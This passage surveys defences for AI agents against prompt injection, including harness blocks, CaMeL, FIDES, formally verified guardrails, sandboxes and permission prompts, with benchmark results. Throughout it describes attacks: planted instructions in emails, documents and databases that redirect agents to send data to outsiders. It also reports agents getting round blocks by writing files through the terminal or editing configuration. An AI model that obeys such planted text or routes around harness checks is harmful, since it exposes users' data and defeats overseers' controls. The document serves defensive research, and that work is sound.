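These are large effects for a sentence or two of added text, and they are a good reason to label every outside source, but they are less reliable as estimates of how well labels work in general. Each figure comes from 20 runs, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. Han also chose the combination of model and attack for which Hermes had shown the greatest advantage, and the attacks followed a fixed procedure instead of adapting to the warning. Every run was an attack, so the test didn't measure how often a model would refuse a harmless tool with the same label. If every tool carries a warning,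 the model may refuse too often, or the warning may give it no useful information.

Han also found that a model could refuse once and comply the next time it received exactly the same input. A block in the harness doesn't have this problem, and it can work even when the model fails completely. In one combination of OpenClaw and the Kimi K2.7 Code model, the model was misled in all 20 runs, but no attack succeeded.

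Blocks were less effective overall because they covered too few of the routes to the same action. When Hermes blocked the model from writing a file with one tool, the model sometimes wrote it through the terminal. When OpenClaw's list of permitted commands stopped an action, the model sometimes edited the configuration file directly. Anderson's condition that a system must always invoke its monitor means that a rule about writing files has to cover every tool that can write them.

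## Policy checks outside the model, before a tool call runs

A tool call is only text until the harness executes it. Code that runs before execution can reject the call, whether it came from a planted instruction, a dishonest router or the model's own mistake. This is the last point where a check can prevent harm, because any later check comes after the command has run. Earlier checks depend on a model's judgement or can't detect what happens downstream.

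Ordinary code can also come much closer than a model to meeting Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor, if its files and settings are outside the folders the agent may edit and no tool can bypass it. A rule of a few lines is small enough to test fully, although the harness and operating system it runs on are not.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such a check on the assumption that the attacker already controlled the model. For 609 pairings of a user's task with an attack, it directly inserted malicious tool calls from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. The model's own resistance therefore had almost no effect on the outcome, which depended on the check.

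A tool call often doesn't contain enough information to determine whether it should be allowed. An email to an unfamiliar address looks the same whether the user typed the address or an attacker planted it, so the policy check needs a record of where each argument came from.

### CaMeL and a changed recipient

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps such a record. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it through tasks such as one in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the project report and says that Bob's address is in the latest email.

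1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
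4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags, so the address carries the email's tag.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call.

The program might look like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
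address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
report = get_file("project report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

If an attacker wrote the email, an instruction in it to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the program was complete before anyone opened the email and has no line that forwards a mailbox. An instruction to give the attacker's address as Bob's is more dangerous. The quarantined model may follow it, and the program would then send the report to the attacker without departing from the plan. This attack works against Willison's earlier dual-LLM pattern, which has the two models but not the tags.

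CaMeL can enforce a rule that `send_email` runs only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source. If the address comes from an untrusted email, the interpreter blocks the call or prompts the user to approve it. A second rule can check that the recipient is allowed to read the report being sent.

The first rule doesn't detect that the address has changed. Bob's real address would come from the same email and carry the same tag, so the rule would also block the honest message unless the user approved it or had already listed the address as trusted. The rule therefore works however the attacker words the email, but it also interrupts ordinary tasks.

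### Tasks lost to the plan and to the policy

AgentDojo measures this loss of usefulness with 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the security company SentinelAI, gives CaMeL's original score as 67%. Later results were lower. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) and blocked all 629 attacks, while the paper's own rival system completed 59 tasks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 (51%) with Claude Haiku 4.5.

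For comparison, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 completed between 75% and 89% of the same tasks with no defence. The runs used different models and adaptations, so the gap between any two of these figures is only a rough guide to how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

In the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 tasks failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and the policies blocked at least 17 others even though there was no attack. Better models should reduce the planning failures. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured these separately by running teams of CaMeL agents without policies on industrial maintenance tasks. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the agents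 had to commit to a plan before seeing any data.

A better model doesn't help when the policy forbids the task. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on, and each of the two models they tried completed 18 of 48 runs. With the policies off, CaMeL completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a rule against acting on untrusted text has to block.

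Fixing failing tests is awkward for CaMeL for two reasons. The planning model can't specify which lines to change without the test output. It could write a program that passes the test output and auth.ts to the quarantined model, saves the edited file and reruns the tests, but the edit is untrusted data, and rerunning the tests executes it. A strict policy would forbid that run. If a looser policy allowed it, the edited code could do anything the test process can do, so the fixed list of tool calls would offer little protection.

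Longer tasks also need much longer plans. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Running two models adds time. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add to the prompt.

### FIDES keeps the model in the loop

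*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, in which the agent works in the usual loop, without a complete plan in advance, while the harness tracks two labels on every piece of data. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it. For example, if the agent combines data for Ann, Bob and Carol with data for Bob, Carol and Dan, only Bob and Carol may read the result.

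Two rules use these labels. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if trusted data alone led to it. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees trusted results in full. It may open a variable, but this makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the harness then refuses consequential calls. Alternatively, a quarantined model can answer a question about the hidden text in a restricted format, such as yes or no to whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can cause a wrong answer but can't fit an instruction into one bit, so a policy can let the agent act on the answer.

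Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Policy checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

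With the checks on, an agent that hides untrusted text completes some of the tasks that an ordinary agent fails. Its advantage grew from 8 points to 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either agent, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that AgentDojo misjudged or that the policies deliberately allowed. This result depends on their labels, which marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Nobody deploying an agent has a list of the fields that attacks will use. The result is therefore good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often the labels would be right in practice.

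### What the proofs cover

CaMeL's design prevents untrusted data from adding steps to a plan, but no theorem covers its interpreter, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in it, including one through a branch that the program doesn't take. For example, a program might set `rich` to true, then reset it to false if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the reset never runs, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as depending on the secret balance. A later line can then send an email if `rich` is true, which reveals that the balance is high. A planning model that sees only an honest request is unlikely to write such a program, so this flaw weakens the formal guarantee more than it helps an ordinary attacker.

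Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's method of tracking labels ensures explicit secrecy, which means that the agent never copies secret data directly to a place where an outsider can see it. This property doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of tools, so it would permit an email whose mere existence reveals the balance. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing such inferences would rule out most useful tasks. The proof also treats the model as deterministic.

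Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for a small programming language they designed, and a computer has checked the proof. If two runs differ only in data that an observer is not allowed to see, the observer gets the same distribution of results from both, except that one run may fail to finish. The same theorem covers untrusted data and the actions it must not influence. A plan can override this protection with an explicit "endorse" instruction, which marks a piece of untrusted data as trusted and is easy for an auditor to find.

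On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan had endorsed the file because the task required it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, make a harsher assumption: the model itself is the attacker, knows every rule and can plan over many steps. Their system turns each proposed action into logical conditions. A solver, which determines whether a set of such conditions can all hold at once, then checks them against fixed safety rules. Let Φ stand for the rules, and let δ(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The system runs a only if

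δ(s, a) satisfies Φ

If the starting state satisfies Φ, so does every state reached through allowed actions, which means no sequence of those actions can reach a forbidden state. For example, suppose a rule caps transfers at $1,000 a day and the agent tries to move $3,000 in payments of $200. Each payment is under the cap, but the state includes the day's total, so the system rejects the sixth payment.

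The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the check, nobody alters the solver or the rules, and the logical conditions match what the action does. The last requirement is easy to meet for a bank transfer and very hard for a shell command. Wu and colleagues report no successful attacks and no false alarms in two scenarios, a series of money transfers and an attempt to take data out of a simulated company. The core calculation averaged 0.44 milliseconds. Two scenarios are too few to show how many varied office tasks an agent could complete under such rules.

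| System | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted data can't add steps to the plan (by design, not by proof) | Honest request, correct policies | 67% completed originally, 30% and 51% in later runs |
| FIDES | The agent doesn't copy secrets directly to outsiders | Correct labels, trusted tool descriptions | 50% completed, against 84% with no defence |
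| Garby and colleagues' language | Hidden or untrusted data doesn't affect protected results | Correct labels, checks on every sensitive tool, no endorsement | Little or none on banking tasks, with endorsement |
| Wu and colleagues' guardrail | No sequence of allowed actions breaks the rules | Complete coverage, accurate translation, intact solver | No false alarms in its own scenarios |

### Permission prompts, allowlists and sandboxes

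Current coding agents mostly rely on simpler checks that don't track where data came from. A permission prompt shows the user a command and waits for approval. Unlike a fixed rule, a prompt draws on the user's knowledge of the task, but people who see many prompts start to approve them without reading.

Approval prompts would be more useful if there were fewer of them. Tallam and Miller propose letting read-only actions on open data through, asking for a quick confirmation when untrusted data affects a change to the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. The planner in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) applies FIDES's policies but looks for a way to do the task without violating them, so it needs a person's approval less often. But approval doesn't recover every task. In *Bounded Agents*, the task completion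 rate still fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions that required approval.

An allowlist approves commands by name or pattern. It works well for commands that always do the same thing, but not for `npm test`, which also runs any code that an earlier edit planted.

A sandbox limits what a command can reach instead of judging the command. If the tests run without network access and can read only the project folder, hostile code in the edit can't read the developer's keys or send them anywhere. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, which makes a sandbox the best of the simple gates for coding. But it can't tell a correct edit from a backdoor, and a backdoor in auth.ts takes effect when the developer deploys the code outside the sandbox. A sandbox also can't prevent misuse of what it permits. In Tallam and Miller's example, an agent that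 is allowed to send email can email secrets.

Automatic approval replaces the person with rules or a reviewing model. A reviewing model may miss the same attacks as the agent, so it is safer to show it only the user's request and the proposed call, although this gives it less evidence for judging the call's arguments. A developer can reasonably let an agent approve its own commands inside a tight sandbox and still require a person's approval for actions that affect anything outside it, such as publishing a package or pushing code to a shared repository.

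### When the gate fails or the machine is compromised

Like a crashed Claude Code hook, a system that tracks data can fail open. This happens if it loses a value's tag and then treats the value as trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues' system avoids this by treating a value as untrusted if it can't establish the value's origin before the plan runs. It therefore rejects some safe plans, as systems that fail closed usually do.

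None of these gates can stop an attacker who controls the machine it runs on. Malware with the developer's permissions can edit the policy, replace the interpreter or run the command directly. The LiteLLM malware that ran whenever Python started would have run alongside any gate written in Python on the same machine. Wu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nobody can alter the part of the system that does the checking.

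A company can make the assumption more realistic by running the gate on a separate machine and keeping the credentials for email, payments and deployment only there. Malware on the laptop could then request a payment but couldn't make one unless the gate approved it. Commands that run on the laptop would still be exposed.

A dishonest router is a particular problem for CaMeL because the planning model's program passes through the router, which could write the attacker's address directly into the program. Nikolaou and colleagues' system treats values written into the program as trusted, so the rule about recipients would allow the email. A rule about who may read the report could still block the email, but having the provider sign the program would be a better fix.

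These checks protect the user but do little against misuse by the user. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists an honest user request as one of CaMeL's assumptions. Users can also remove a check that runs on their own machines. A tool's operator can enforce limits that users can't remove, as a bank does when it caps daily transfers on its own servers.

### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which recipients are trusted, which actions are consequential and who may read each document. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that asks ordinary users to think about security policies. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools, each with its own Python policy, will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

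A few general rules can cover many tools. Costa and colleagues used three for all of AgentDojo. Tool developers could supply default rules, and a company could keep and test shared rules in one place. A model can also help draft rules. In Nikolaou and colleagues' system, a model reads the user's request and proposes rules using a fixed list of forms, such as "B only after A". Ordinary code then rejects any proposal that names an unknown tool and translates the rest into logic. This prevents malformed rules, but a well-formed rule can still misstate what the user wanted.

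Labels are harder to centralise than rules. One email may contain a trusted colleague's words and a stranger's forwarded message, so a single label for the whole email will be too strict for the colleague's words or too lax for the stranger's.

### Harm in text

Some attacks succeed without the agent making a forbidden tool call. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a hidden line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. The agent includes the line in its summary, and the user obeys it. CaMeL's policies apply to tool calls, so they don't examine the summary. A harness already tracks which content comes from untrusted sources, so it can reduce the risk by marking those parts of an answer. It can also run a text classifier on the answer. The classifier can make mistakes, but it runs in addition to the policy checks.

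In misuse cases, the model's text alone is often enough to cause harm. A user who asks for attack code can copy it from the screen without triggering a tool call, so only the model's refusals or the provider's filters can help.

### Permitted steps that add up

A policy that examines one call at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Chu treats harm from combinations of authorised actions as a basic property of agents. Reading a customer list and posting to a public channel may each be legitimate, but doing one after the other may not be. Labels handle this example because the post would carry the list's restrictions, but they don't help when the order of the steps matters or a required step is missing.

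Nikolaou and colleagues address such cases by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. Their system converts CaMeL's program into a diagram of its possible states and uses a model checker, a program that explores every path through such a diagram. One rule for a security team says that an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after approval:

AG(isolate ⇒ approval requested)

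AG means "in every state on every path". If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path so the planning model can repair the program before it has any effect. In a test, the system caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL's policies caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how often it matters. The rule above ensures only that the plan includes a request for approval, not that anyone grants it, so the approval tool must halt the program if approval is denied.

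Checking a whole plan doesn't help if the plan is split among agents that each see only part of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which every agent ran CaMeL without policies. One agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and an orchestrator divided the work. The user asked them to send Julie a summary on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first agent and the orchestrator treated the database's contents as data. The orchestrator's program then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added a step to send the email.

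The proposed repair splits each request between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags when it passes to the next agent. In tests of five models on 949 attacked tasks each, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the repair. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so this fixed set of attacks is too weak to show what the repair adds for the strongest models. On the maintenance tasks, the repair lowered performance by an average of 3.2 percentage points more than CaMeL alone did.

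The repair applies to teams where each agent takes requests from only one other agent. Agents that share a memory or message one another freely have no single boundary where an interpreter could separate instructions from data.
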